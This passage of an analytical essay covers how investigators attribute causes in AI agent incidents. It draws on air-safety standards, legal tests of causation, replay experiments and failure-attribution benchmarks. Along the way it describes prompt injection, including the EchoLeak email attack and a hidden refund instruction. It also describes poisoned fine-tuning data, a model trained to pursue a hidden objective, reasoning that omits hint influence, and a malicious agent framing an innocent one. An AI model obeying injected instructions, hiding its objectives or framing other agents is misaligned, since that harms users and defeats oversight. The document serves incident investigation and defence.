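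The same thing could happen to the firm's skipped review of its retrieval store. If the corrupted entry is 70% likely to have caused the bad advice, and a review would have had a 70% chance of catching the entry, both the entry and the skipped review are contributing factors. But the chance that a review would have prevented the bad advice is 49%, so a client who sued over the skipped review would narrowly fail to prove causation. This is the conjunction problem again. The ATSB accepts this result and concedes that an investigator may be able to say only that the accident "may" not have happened without a remote factor.

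The ATSB accepts weaker proof here because the factors furthest from an accident are often the most useful to fix. For example, a better roster protects every crew, not just the one ship that retraining a mate would protect. The ATSB's investigators used to list a factor only if they were nearly certain it was connected to the accident, and their lists consisted mostly of pilots' actions and broken parts.

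The ATSB applies its 66% standard to findings about what contributed to an accident, but uses the risk to future flights to decide what needs fixing. After a Boeing 747 ran off the end of a wet runway at Bangkok in 1999, the investigators reported that the runway had no grooves to drain water, although they did not think this had contributed to the accident. A 66% threshold for repairs would seem too high for a body that exists to prevent accidents. If missing the true cause is nine times as bad as making a needless repair, the earlier formula justifies a repair at a probability of just over 10%. An AI developer could likewise block injected instructions without first deciding whether one had caused the incident.

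### Too low, too precise or too rigid

The Lockhart River report was the first major test of the method, and it started a dispute. The ATSB had listed weaknesses in how the regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), oversaw the airline. CASA told the inquest that 66% was too low to be a reliable guide to causes. It also argued that the ATSB, in its model of accidents, assumed there would always be an organisation to blame. AeroSafety World (2008) reports that the head of a government review and the state coroner both found most of the criticism unwarranted.

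The coroner objected that nobody can measure judgments about human behaviour so precisely. The ATSB replied that the figure only indicates what "probably" means, and that any standard, including "more likely than not", requires the same kind of estimate. This reply seems right, although a printed percentage is easier to mistake for a measurement.

He also asked why every finding should need the same level of certainty. Australian courts follow a principle from the 1938 case *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, under which a graver allegation needs stronger evidence. The ATSB takes more care over allegations such as sabotage but won't apply the principle generally. Suppose two pilots make the same mistake and only one of the flights ends in deaths. Under *Briginshaw*, investigators would need better evidence to list the mistake in the fatal case, and later counts of how often it contributed to accidents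 would be distorted. The argument applies equally to AI, where a register of incidents is useful only if investigators classify harmless incidents and disasters in the same way.

The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* still uses the three tests and the word "probably", though the term is now just "contributing factor".

### Factors and records for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues adapt this tradition to AI agents. They sort the possible factors into three classes and match each class with the records needed to test it.

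| Class | What it covers | In the advisory case | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, learning methods, the system prompt, and the code connecting the model to its tools | Poisoned data, the model update | Training details, a log of changes to each version, access to the model |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent works with | The corrupted entry, an injected instruction, the faulty payment check | Prompts, retrieved documents, the tool's permissions, state and errors |
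| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Treating a planted document or a hidden command as trustworthy | The model's written reasoning, its outputs and its actions |

A cognitive error comes last in the causal chain, and the system and contextual factors explain why it happened, so it isn't a fifth rival to the four causes of the bad advice. Ezell and colleagues use the label to describe observable behaviour, without implying a human-like mind. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

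They would put some of this information in every incident report, including the exact version of the model, the settings that affect its random choices, and logs with personal details removed. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs, the training details and the tool's state before and after the incident, and give them to investigators on request. In 2025, the paper notes, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. If a client discovered the fraud after two months, the conversations might therefore no longer exist. The paper recommends longer storage for agents in riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions.

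Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues can name a factor in each of the framework's three classes, but the public evidence leaves a gap in every one. Nobody outside Microsoft knows exactly how the filters worked or which emails would have got past them. It is also unclear whether Copilot failed to recognise the command as malicious or recognised it and followed it anyway. The last gap matters for the repair, because training a model to spot hidden commands won't help if it already spots them.

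The framework produces a list of hypotheses but has no scale for rating how strongly the evidence supports each one. Investigators could use the ATSB's scale for this, provided that they were as willing as the ATSB to write "undetermined".

### When a probable link triggers a report

European law already uses different levels of confidence to decide when a company must report an incident. Article 73 of the AI Act requires a report after a death if the company suspects a causal link to the AI system, and after any other serious incident if there is a "reasonable likelihood" of such a link. The Act does not define "reasonable likelihood" as a percentage.

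The link in question is between the AI system and the incident, so the provider would not need to know which of the four causes had changed the advice. Suppose the advisory assistant were on the Act's high-risk list and the loss counted as a serious incident. A 40% chance that the advice caused the loss would not satisfy a civil court, but it could reasonably count as a likelihood worth reporting. The provider could then send an incomplete first report with the mechanism marked "undetermined" and revise the grades as the investigation continued.

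Article 73 has little practical effect yet because it depends on the Act's high-risk classification, which has not started to apply. Under the 2026 amendments, it starts in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The general-purpose models behind such systems come under separate rules. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for these models, which asks developers for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and an analysis of root causes. They point out that the EU had not explained how to do that analysis or what evidence to base it on.

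### Grading the evidence as well as the finding

In August 2026, Sardianos and colleagues proposed *HANSARD*, which would limit what an investigator may claim according to the kind of evidence available. They assume that the agents under investigation, or whoever controls the logs, may have tampered with the record, so their four tiers depend heavily on who kept it.

| Tier | Evidence | What the investigator may claim |
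|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account that fits the order of events in the logs | A hypothesis, which does not count as evidence |
| E1 | A sealed record from one recorder outside the agents' control, with proof that nobody changed or removed entries | What the record contains, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | E1 plus tests of what would have happened otherwise, with the margin of error and the extent of the search stated | That something caused the harm |
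| E3 | E2 confirmed by independent recorders in separately controlled systems | That a named person or organisation was behind it |

The margin-of-error requirement at E2 is hard to meet. In the earlier replay example, with 20 runs of each kind, the 95% range for the 20-point difference is about −6 to +46 points, so the test doesn't meet the requirement. With 200 runs of each kind and the same rates, the range would be about 12 to 28 points, which would support a causal claim if the firm also had a sealed record.

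*HANSARD* is strictest about naming people. It expects E1 evidence to be the most common because it is easy to gather, and warns that investigators who use it to blame a named party can accuse the wrong one with great confidence. This precaution is sensible because a firm's own logs might show that the provider updated the model the day before the advice changed, and a press release could easily turn that coincidence into an accusation.

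The bottom tier, by contrast, is too restrictive. The advisory firm has only ordinary logs, so all its findings would be at E0, and the table reserves advice on repairs for E1. But the firm should remove a document recommending a fraud from its retrieval store without waiting to install a tamper-proof recorder.

The tiers also differ from the ATSB's scale in that they grade the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the finding. An investigator could be 95% sure of a finding from ordinary logs, and the finding would still be E0. If a report gave both grades, an engineer could act on a probable finding, and a journalist could see that nobody had tested it.

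### Whether a list hides the decisive factor

Critics of graded findings complain that a long list treats a decisive mistake as one item among many. Young and colleagues made this complaint about the ATSB's report on the Bangkok accident. The crew had begun to abandon the landing when the captain cancelled the decision, and the ATSB listed the cancellation as one of five crew actions that had contributed to the accident. Young and colleagues thought it was the critical event and deserved more weight. They also argued that none of the organisational problems identified in the report had influenced the captain's decision.

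The ATSB answered that it had looked for reasons behind the captain's decision and found none that the evidence supported. It could trace the other four actions to conditions that might cause another accident, such as the airline's procedures and training for wet runways, and work on those conditions led to substantial improvements. It also thinks people choose the "most important" factor to suit their purposes, especially when their money or reputation is at stake. In the advisory case, the provider would presumably choose the firm's skipped review, and the firm the provider's training data.

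This answer helps anyone trying to prevent the next accident, but a reader may also want to know how much each factor contributed to this one. The ATSB refuses to rank factors by contribution, partly because readers would treat the ranking as one of blame. It could still publish two likelihoods for each factor, one for its nearest link and one for its connection to the harm. The skipped review would then be listed at 70% and 49%, and readers would see that it was not a proven cause of the client's loss. Some readers would use the second number to assign blame, but they already use the unranked list that way.

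### Whether graded findings stay out of court

The other objection is that the findings will influence lawsuits whatever investigators intend. A 2000 RAND study, which the ATSB quotes at length, found that lawyers on both sides waited for the NTSB's probable cause and called such findings a "roadmap to liability", despite the ban on using the Board's reports as evidence. The attention also led people to demand more certainty for more prominent accidents before the Board could call a cause "probable", sometimes as much as in a criminal trial.

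Australia tries to prevent this in several ways. Civil and criminal courts cannot use an ATSB report, and police and regulators must gather their own evidence. According to the ATSB's *About investigation reports*, the reports never name individuals, although they name operators and other large organisations that made a substantial contribution. The link-by-link method is also meant to help, because it doesn't answer the question a court asks. In a 2009 article for *ISASI Forum*, a magazine for air safety investigators, Walker argued that courts and safety inquiries should treat causation differently because they have different purposes.

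Careful definitions only help people who read them. On the day the Lockhart River report came out, CASA's chief executive denied that CASA had caused the pilots' errors, which the report had not claimed. The report had linked CASA's oversight to the airline's poor safety management, and linked that management through several more steps to events in the cockpit. CASA later agreed that the link-by-link method was better for prevention, but saw virtually no hope of explaining such a chain accurately in a few seconds of radio or television.

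AI companies have more reason to worry, since most of their incident reports aren't protected by anything like the American or Australian bans. Ezell and colleagues think that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from reporting fully. Grading the findings doesn't solve this, because a lawyer can quote "likely" and leave out the definition.

A legal ban on using the report in court would do more, but it shouldn't cover the logs and training records. The defrauded client has no other way to learn what happened inside the model, so excluding those records would protect the provider and harm the client. It would be better to follow the American rule, which keeps the Board's conclusions out of the trial but lets the parties use the facts. Investigators could then write frankly about what probably happened, and the client's own expert could examine the same records and argue for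 a different conclusion.

### Comparing explanations to choose the next test

Comparison is still useful to investigators who reject it as a standard of proof, and the ATSB's own guidelines rely on it heavily. Investigators must put the evidence for and against each proposed finding in a table, including anything they would have expected to see but didn't. They also have to consider other explanations of the same evidence and prefer those that need fewer and simpler assumptions. For example, if everyone on board an aircraft has lost consciousness, investigators compare how well a lack of oxygen and a toxic gas would explain the evidence. The ATSB's *Analysis checklists* (2020) still treat safety factors as hypotheses to define and test.

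Comparing explanations is most useful for deciding what to test next, because a test can distinguish two explanations only if they predict different results. If the provider has kept the old model, an investigator could run it many times with an empty retrieval store, no saved conversations and no outside text. The model should keep recommending the fraudulent product if poisoned data or the update changed its advice, and should stop if the cause was a corrupted entry or an injected instruction.

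On the original figures, the recommendations have a 55% chance of continuing. If they did, the probability of poisoned data would rise from 40% to 73% (0.40/0.55), which is enough for the ATSB to list it as a contributing factor. If they stopped, the probability would be 56% for the corrupted entry and 44% for the injected instruction. A civil court could then accept the corrupted entry as the cause, but a safety investigator would put everything back except the suspicious document and run the model again.

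## Whether evidence from an opaque system can separate rival causes

The choice of standard matters most when the evidence is poor. If tests on the advisory assistant raised the probability of poisoned data from 0.40 to 0.95, the client would win on either reading of the civil standard, and a safety investigator would list the data as a contributing factor. If no test could change that probability from 0.40, the choice of standard would decide the case. How much the dispute over standards matters therefore depends partly on how often evidence from an AI system can distinguish one cause from another.

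Evidence from an opaque system can separate rival causes only if it would probably look different under each one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example of evidence that would not. They examined a collection of 24,000 test runs of AI agents under attack and asked how the harmful content had reached the agents. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, it had arrived in a response from an outside service. This figure does not show that outside services are a more dangerous route than others, because the test designers had used that route in 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. The figure would be about the same if the route made no difference.

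The assistant's bad advice has the same weakness. Any of the four causes would lead it to recommend the fraudulent product, so even after a thousand more recommendations, the odds favoring poisoned data over the corrupted entry would stay at 1.6 to 1.

### What each investigator can find out

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by their access to the system. White-box access covers the model's weights and training data, grey-box access covers the logs and settings of its deployment, and black-box access covers only its inputs and outputs. In their version of the case, the fine-tuning data have been poisoned, and the parties differ in how close they come to discovering this.

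| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | White-box | A technique called training-data attribution links the advice to poisoned examples | High |
| Advisory firm | Grey-box | The retrieval entry alone does not reproduce the advice, and the payment checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Outside regulator | Black-box | The harmful pattern is systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or in what the model read | Low |

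The regulator has low confidence because a poisoned model and a clean model that has read a corrupted document can give the same advice. The regulator also has to work with a surrogate, a substitute model built from the assistant's observable behaviour. The surrogate may reproduce that behaviour without sharing its cause.

The firm can test the retrieval entry because it controls the store. On the illustrative figures, ruling out only that entry raises the probability of poisoned data from 40% to 53% (0.40/0.75). That could be just enough for a civil court, but the firm still cannot tell poisoned data from a bad update, since both are inside a model it cannot open. Its finding about the payment checks also helps, because if the checks ran as configured and a forbidden payment still went through, the fault was probably in the rules somebody wrote for them.

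The provider's rating of "high" looks generous. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call techniques such as training-data attribution indicators, not automatic proof of a cause, because in large models the results are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The finding is more believable because it goes against the provider's interests. If the provider had reported that its data were clean, a court would have had good reason to want an independent check.

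Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The chips that run the model may overwrite its intermediate calculations within a single request. The full text given to the model, including any retrieved document, is usually lost when the request ends unless somebody logged it. The training data last longest and often reveal the most about poisoning, but usually only the developer has them. A defrauded client will therefore investigate too late to recover the calculations and will have no access to the training data.

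Delay creates a further problem if the provider has changed the model. If an update after the incident happened to remove the effect of the poisoned examples, a regulator who tested the current model would find nothing wrong and might clear the provider. The regulator could ask which version was running at the time, but usually couldn't verify the answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed output to the exact model, settings and retrieval store behind it. The EU AI Act's logging rules are a step toward such a record but do not define one.

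### Running the event again

If the original model is still available, investigators can measure what each suspected cause contributed by replaying the incident without that cause and seeing how far the rate of harm falls.

Suppose the firm and the provider cooperate. They take a conversation in which the assistant recommended the fraudulent product and rerun it 200 times under each of three conditions, counting every recommendation of the product as harm.

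| Condition | Runs with harm | Rate | Drop from the unaltered rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 180 | 0.90 | |
| Without the retrieval entry | 172 | 0.86 | 0.04 ± 0.06 |
| With the earlier fine-tune | 20 | 0.10 | 0.80 ± 0.06 |

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n* is the number of runs in each condition, the 95% interval is approximately

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

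The interval for the retrieval entry runs from −0.02 to 0.10, so the entry may have had no effect on this conversation and is unlikely to have raised the rate of harm by more than about ten percentage points. The interval for the fine-tune runs from 0.74 to 0.86, which leaves no serious doubt that the fine-tune made a large difference.

A court has a slightly different question, whether *this* conversation would have gone well without the suspected cause. If the replays are a fair guide to the original, the same figures limit the possible answers. Of every 100 such conversations, 90 go badly with the current fine-tune and 10 with the earlier one. Even if all 10 would also go badly with the current fine-tune, using the earlier one would have prevented at least 80 of the 90 failures, or 89%. Removing the retrieval entry would have prevented between 4 and 14 of the 90, or 4% to 16%. The fine-tune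 is therefore well above the 50% threshold for a but-for cause, and the retrieval entry is well below it.

The result doesn't yet show that the poisoned examples caused the incident, because the earlier fine-tune probably differs from the current one in other ways. To find out, the provider would have to repeat the current fine-tune on the same underlying model, leaving out only those examples. Restoring last month's assistant would remove the update along with the poisoned data, so the provider could not separate their effects. The small drop for the retrieval entry applies only while the current fine-tune is in place, a complication that arises when several causes act together.

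Replay can also find the step at which a single run went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent checks the order and decides to pay, then makes the refund and sends the customer a friendly message. The refund call did the damage, but it only carried out a decision made one step earlier. Shah's program returns to one step, has the same model choose again and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times for each step and counts how often the bad outcome recurs.

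Choosing again at an early step also changes everything after it, so a step that had nothing to do with the failure can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a measurable difference, since the outcome is settled after that. The program found the right step in an invented three-step model for which Shah knew the answer in advance. This is a sensible check on the method, but the model is very different from a real incident.

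### When replay is invalid

A replay is informative only if it reproduces the system that did the harm, and a failure to reproduce it can be easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated agent's task at 24 points, then restored each saved copy and let it continue. The simulated tools failed at random. Although the saved copies were identical by digital fingerprint, the restored runs departed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once they restored that position too, all 24 runs matched the original.

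The restored copies matched each other every time, which is worrying because an investigator who tested only whether the replay was repeatable would have accepted the wrong replay. However, the agent in this experiment followed a fixed script with no language model, and the tasks' final results were the same regardless, so the experiment doesn't show that such a gap would change a real assistant's behaviour.

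Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to measure how closely an unaltered replay matches the original run, and to publish the result, before they draw any conclusions. None of the replay methods they reviewed included this step. In a test like the one with 200 runs, the replays need not reproduce the original word for word, but the rate of harm should match. If the firm's logs showed that the assistant recommended the product in 30% of such conversations at the time, but it did so in 90% of the unaltered replays, the investigators would be testing a different system.

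Replay also fails when the altered history no longer matches the rest of the assistant's environment. If an investigator deletes the unauthorized payment from the assistant's records but leaves the client's account empty, the assistant faces a situation that could never have arisen. Investigators also should not make 200 real payments to test the assistant. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses simulated ones, but these may not behave like the originals.

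### How well AI models find the error in a log

Replay takes effort and access, so many developers instead have an AI model read the log of a failed run and identify where it went wrong. The Who&When benchmark (2025) tests this on 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. For each run, human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Du and Chen give the best original scores as 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

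Later methods are much more accurate. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps and shows an AI model only those and their neighbours. Its best combination named the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the right step in 50.0%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached 69.6% and 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it gave the model the correct answer to each failed task, which a real investigator may not have. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in about 45% of all runs without those answers.

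Long logs remain a problem. Luo and colleagues found the exact step at most 23.6% of the time, and came within five steps 36% of the time, on a different set of logs that average 156 steps. The advisory assistant's log would be even longer because its trouble lasted for weeks.

Some scores make the methods look better than they are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on one set of test runs, always naming the last step is right 96% of the time. Errors that researchers plant also seem easier to find than natural ones. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying part of a successful run and then inserting a mistake. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, found the faulty step in 57% to 81% of the planted failures they tested, depending on the type of agent team, against 31% and 54% on the two parts of the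 original benchmark. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, reached 91.4% on planted failures after training on others of the same kind, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because scores on them are already close to the maximum. Before testing, Guo and colleagues removed clues that could reveal the inserted mistake. In 636 of 811 runs from one system, the mistake was the only message that didn't match the system's own planning record.

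Other scores may be unfairly low. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations, and attributes the poor results largely to benchmarks that accept only one. *Structural Baselines* provides some support for this, since an AI judge did much better on one set of runs once it was told what counted as decisive when an agent had given up.

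Even a tool with a better score would not show the client what caused the bad advice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that a reader of a finished log cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They cite research in which agents often failed to check their work in successful runs too. A correct answer on the benchmark is also a step in the log, but somebody poisoned the training data before the log began. A perfect reader would pick the message in which the assistant first recommended the product, and all four rival causes would explain that message. These tools are useful for choosing which part of a long record to replay.

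### Evidence from inside the model

Training-data attribution estimates how far each training example pushed the model towards a particular output. In work presented in 2025, Google researchers applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and its whole training text. The examples that most influenced an answer were often not the ones that stated it, and an ordinary keyword search was better than attribution at finding the ones that did. So if the provider searches its fine-tuning data for the name of the fraudulent product and finds nothing, that doesn't rule out the data as a cause. A high attribution score is a good reason to retrain the model without that example and see whether the advice changes, but the result of retraining is stronger evidence than the score.

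Researchers use interpretability tools to infer what a model is doing from its internal calculations. Anthropic tested these tools in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, using a mixture of interpretability tools, data searches and questions to the model, while the team that could only query the model failed. One planted objective and four teams is not much evidence, but the result fits Dehghantanha and Homayoun's ranking of access.

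Jin and colleagues use internal signals differently. A separate language model reads the log, and they train a program to find the decisive step from that model's internal activity. Before training, the activity barely distinguished the decisive step from the others. After training, the program ranked the right step first in 45.4% and 33.3% of runs on the two parts of Who&When. This improves the reading of logs, but it does not show what happened inside the model that failed.

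The easiest evidence to get is the model's own account of its reasons, but that account often leaves out what influenced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may differ. But if the advisory assistant left out influences as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, its reasoning would fail to mention the retrieval entry 75% of the time even when the entry had caused the advice. Finding no mention would therefore lower the probability that the corrupted entry was the cause only from 0.25 to 0.20. A mention would be much stronger evidence, because a model is less likely to mention a document that had no influence on it.

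Asking the assistant to look for its own mistakes has a similar weakness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers showed models the same false claims, labeled either as the model's own earlier thoughts or as the words of a user or a tool. Changing the label shifted the rate at which models openly corrected the claims by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator would do better to give the record to a different model without saying who wrote what.

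### When the true cause is not on the list

All of this evidence bears only on causes that somebody has thought of. This is a serious limitation in AI because researchers are still discovering new kinds of failure. In early 2025, for example, researchers reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. An investigator in 2024 who found no mention of the fraudulent product in the fine-tuning data would have had no reason to suspect insecure code in that data.

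Comparing known explanations cannot reveal that the true cause is missing from the list. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the true cause is something nobody has described. The probability of poisoned data falls from 0.40 to 0.32 and that of the corrupted entry from 0.25 to 0.20, so poisoned data is still 1.6 times as probable. The combined probability of the two known causes on the provider's side falls from 0.55 to 0.44, which could change the result under an absolute threshold. But the threshold helps only if somebody assigns a probability to unknown causes, and there is no good way to decide what it should be.

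AI judges make this worse because they seem to name a culprit even when there is none. Du and Chen gave them records of accidents in which nobody was at fault, and the judges always blamed someone. Liao and colleagues suggest that methods built around particular patterns of failure, including their own, may miss failures that follow a different pattern. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sensibly include the possibility that the model worked as designed and produced a harmful output without any attack.

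Replay is the best answer to the problem, because an investigator can remove part of a system without knowing what is wrong with it. Going back to the earlier fine-tune would remove a batch of bad code along with everything else in the later data. If the harm continued after the investigators had removed every suspected cause on their list, they would know the list was incomplete. In the example, 20 of the 200 runs still went badly with the earlier fine-tune. The retrieval entry might explain those runs, but if removing it as well made no difference, there would have to be another cause.

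Courts can rarely rerun an accident with one suspected cause changed. The House of Lords could not send the *Popi M* across the same calm sea with sounder plating to see whether she still sank. Investigators of an AI incident can run such tests only if somebody kept the model and the contents of the retrieval store, and the tests reveal little about rare failures. If an assistant goes wrong in one conversation in a thousand, there is an 82% chance that 200 replays will show no harm.

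### What would settle the matter

Nobody has measured how often investigators of AI incidents identify the right cause, but a blind trial could. The organisers would build a few hundred assistants like the advisory firm's and plant a known cause in most of them. Some would have a fault that appears on no published list, and some would have no fault. Separate teams with white-box, grey-box and black-box access would then give a probability for each possible cause, including "something else".

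The results would bear on the choice of standard. A court that accepted the best explanation would seldom be wrong if the teams with grey-box access ranked the true cause first in nine cases out of ten, but it would usually be wrong if they did so in only four. If the white-box teams did far better on the same cases, that would be a strong argument for making providers open their records or bear the burden of proof. The trial would also show whether causes rated 70% likely are true about 70% of the time, which anyone applying a numerical threshold needs to know.

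The scores on *Who&When Pro* suggest that planted causes are easier to find than natural ones. A poor result in a trial that uses planted causes would therefore be more conclusive than a good one.

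## What happens when several causes act together

Explanations are easiest to compare when only one of them can be true, and the illustrative figures for the advisory assistant are based on that assumption. But the weak check on payments may have combined with one of the four suspected causes, and two of the four could have acted at once. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some outcomes have no single point of failure when several AI agents work together, because the agents can jointly produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. An investigator who ranks joint causes against each other may end up choosing between two parts of the same explanation.

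### Three patterns

The but-for test gives a sensible answer in only one of three common patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Without the first cause | Without the second cause | But-for causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Poisoned data makes the assistant attempt a payment, and the weak check lets it through | No loss | No loss | Both |
| Either sufficient | Poisoned data and a false document would each lead the assistant to recommend the product | Same advice | Same advice | Neither |
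| One overtaken | The poisoned model empties the client's account at noon, and at one o'clock the assistant reads a hidden command to make the same transfer | Same loss, an hour later | Same loss | Neither |

If the incident required both the poisoned data and the weak check, it makes no sense to ask which is the more plausible cause, because evidence for one is not evidence against the other. The provider can't avoid responsibility by proving that the check was weak.

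When either cause is enough by itself, the test rules out both, and so does a replay that removes one suspected cause at a time. Suppose the assistant recommends the product in 90% of unaltered replays, 88% without the false document, 87% without the poisoned data and 2% without either. An investigator who never removed both together would conclude that neither mattered. In the earlier replay example, by contrast, restoring the previous fine-tune cut the rate of harm to 10% with the document still in place, so the document was seldom enough by itself.

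American courts make an exception to the but-for test for this pattern. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a railway's fire merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. The railway could not escape liability by arguing that the other fire would have done the same damage. *Summers* was different because only one of the two hunters had caused the injury.

How the causes combine also determines what engineers must repair. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes the factors that are enough to reproduce a failure from those that must change to avoid it. If the payment required both causes, engineers have to recreate both to reproduce it but can prevent it by repairing either. If either cause was enough to produce the bad advice, they can reproduce it with one but must repair both to prevent it.

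### Two better definitions of a cause

Lawyers and computer scientists have each developed a test that handles all three patterns. The lawyers' version is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright set out in 1985. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, and the others in the set would not have been enough on their own.

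The poisoned data and the customer's question, for example, were together enough to produce the bad advice, but the question alone was not, so the poisoned data was a cause. By the same reasoning, the false document was a cause. The overtaken command was not, because the account was already empty when the assistant read the command, so the command was not part of any set that was enough to cause the loss.

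The computer scientists' version is the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, Joseph Halpern's 2015 revision of his earlier work with Judea Pearl. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains that the investigator may hold some other facts as they actually were, then change the suspected cause and check whether the harm disappears. The suspected cause and the harm must both have occurred, and the cause must not include anything unnecessary.

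In the overtaken case, the hidden command moved no money. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the poisoned data, the client keeps the money, so the poisoned data was a cause. Removing the hidden command changes nothing, whichever facts the investigator holds fixed. The investigator may hold other facts only at their actual values, and so can't make something a cause by inventing circumstances. When either of two causes would have been enough on its own, the definition treats the pair as the cause and each member as part of it.

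The two tests usually pick out the same causes. Du and Chen prove that they always do in models where adding a cause can never prevent the harm. Real systems don't always meet this condition, because one agent's command may cancel another's.

### How much each cause contributed

Calling everything a cause doesn't tell a court or an engineer which causes matter most. *Responsibility and blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes giving each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any remaining vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If only one member of a firing squad has a live bullet, that marksman has a degree of 1 and the others have 0.

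Suppose two controllers in a factory each order a robot arm to move while a worker is within reach, and either order alone would have injured the worker. The injury would depend on one order only if the other were removed, so each scores 1/2. With three such orders, each would score 1/3.

*HANSARD* holds that this score does not fit the modified definition, because *k* counts changes to other facts, which the modified definition does not allow. Du and Chen instead divide 1 by the sum of the number of members in the joint cause and the number of facts held fixed, which again gives 1/2 for each of the two orders. *HANSARD* detects redundancy by comparing how much harm disappears when all the agents are removed with how much disappears when they are removed one at a time. In the replay figures above, removing both causes lowers the rate of harm by 88 percentage points, while removing them singly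 lowers it by 2 and 3. An attacker who spread a harmful act over several agents would make each agent look harmless, but would also widen this gap.

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) does calculate shares, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the people who produced it. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop the first car 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, so the cars are responsible for the other 88 percentage points.

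The Shapley value measures how much each car's failure to brake adds to the risk, averaged over the two orders in which the failures can be counted. The first car's failure raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.60 if it is counted first and from 0.20 to 1 if it is counted second, an average increase of 0.64. The average increase for the second car is 0.24. The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. The Shapley value is a sensible measure of what each car could have prevented, but a court that used it to divide damages would charge a manufacturer more for fitting better brakes.

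To compare the measures, suppose that the poisoned data and an injected instruction were each enough to make the assistant attempt the unauthorized payment, and that the payment could not have gone through without the weak check.

| Cause | But-for cause? | NESS cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak payment check | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
| Poisoned data | No | Yes | 1/2 | 1/6 |
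| Injected instruction | No | Yes | 1/2 | 1/6 |

By both scores, the engineers should repair the check first. A court couldn't decide who should pay from either score, since the firm may have had good reason to rely on a check that somebody else designed.

### Audita's records and results

Du and Chen built these ideas into Audita, their auditing system. Each agent signs its messages and lists in each one the earlier messages it acts on and the effect it is meant to have. A recorder seals the messages so that nobody can alter or delete one unnoticed. After an accident, Audita first removes overtaken causes by discarding commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then scores the remaining commands and replays the incident without each proposed cause. It reports only the causes whose removal lowers the risk of harm by a margin set in advance.

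Audita separately checks whether each agent broke a duty. This matters because a malicious agent can frame an innocent one. For example, it could issue a dangerous command only when a particular colleague has sent a routine message, which would make the colleague's message a but-for cause of the accident. In 600 simulated incidents like this, the innocent agent always received the maximum score for causal involvement, but Audita never found it culpable, because it had broken no duty.

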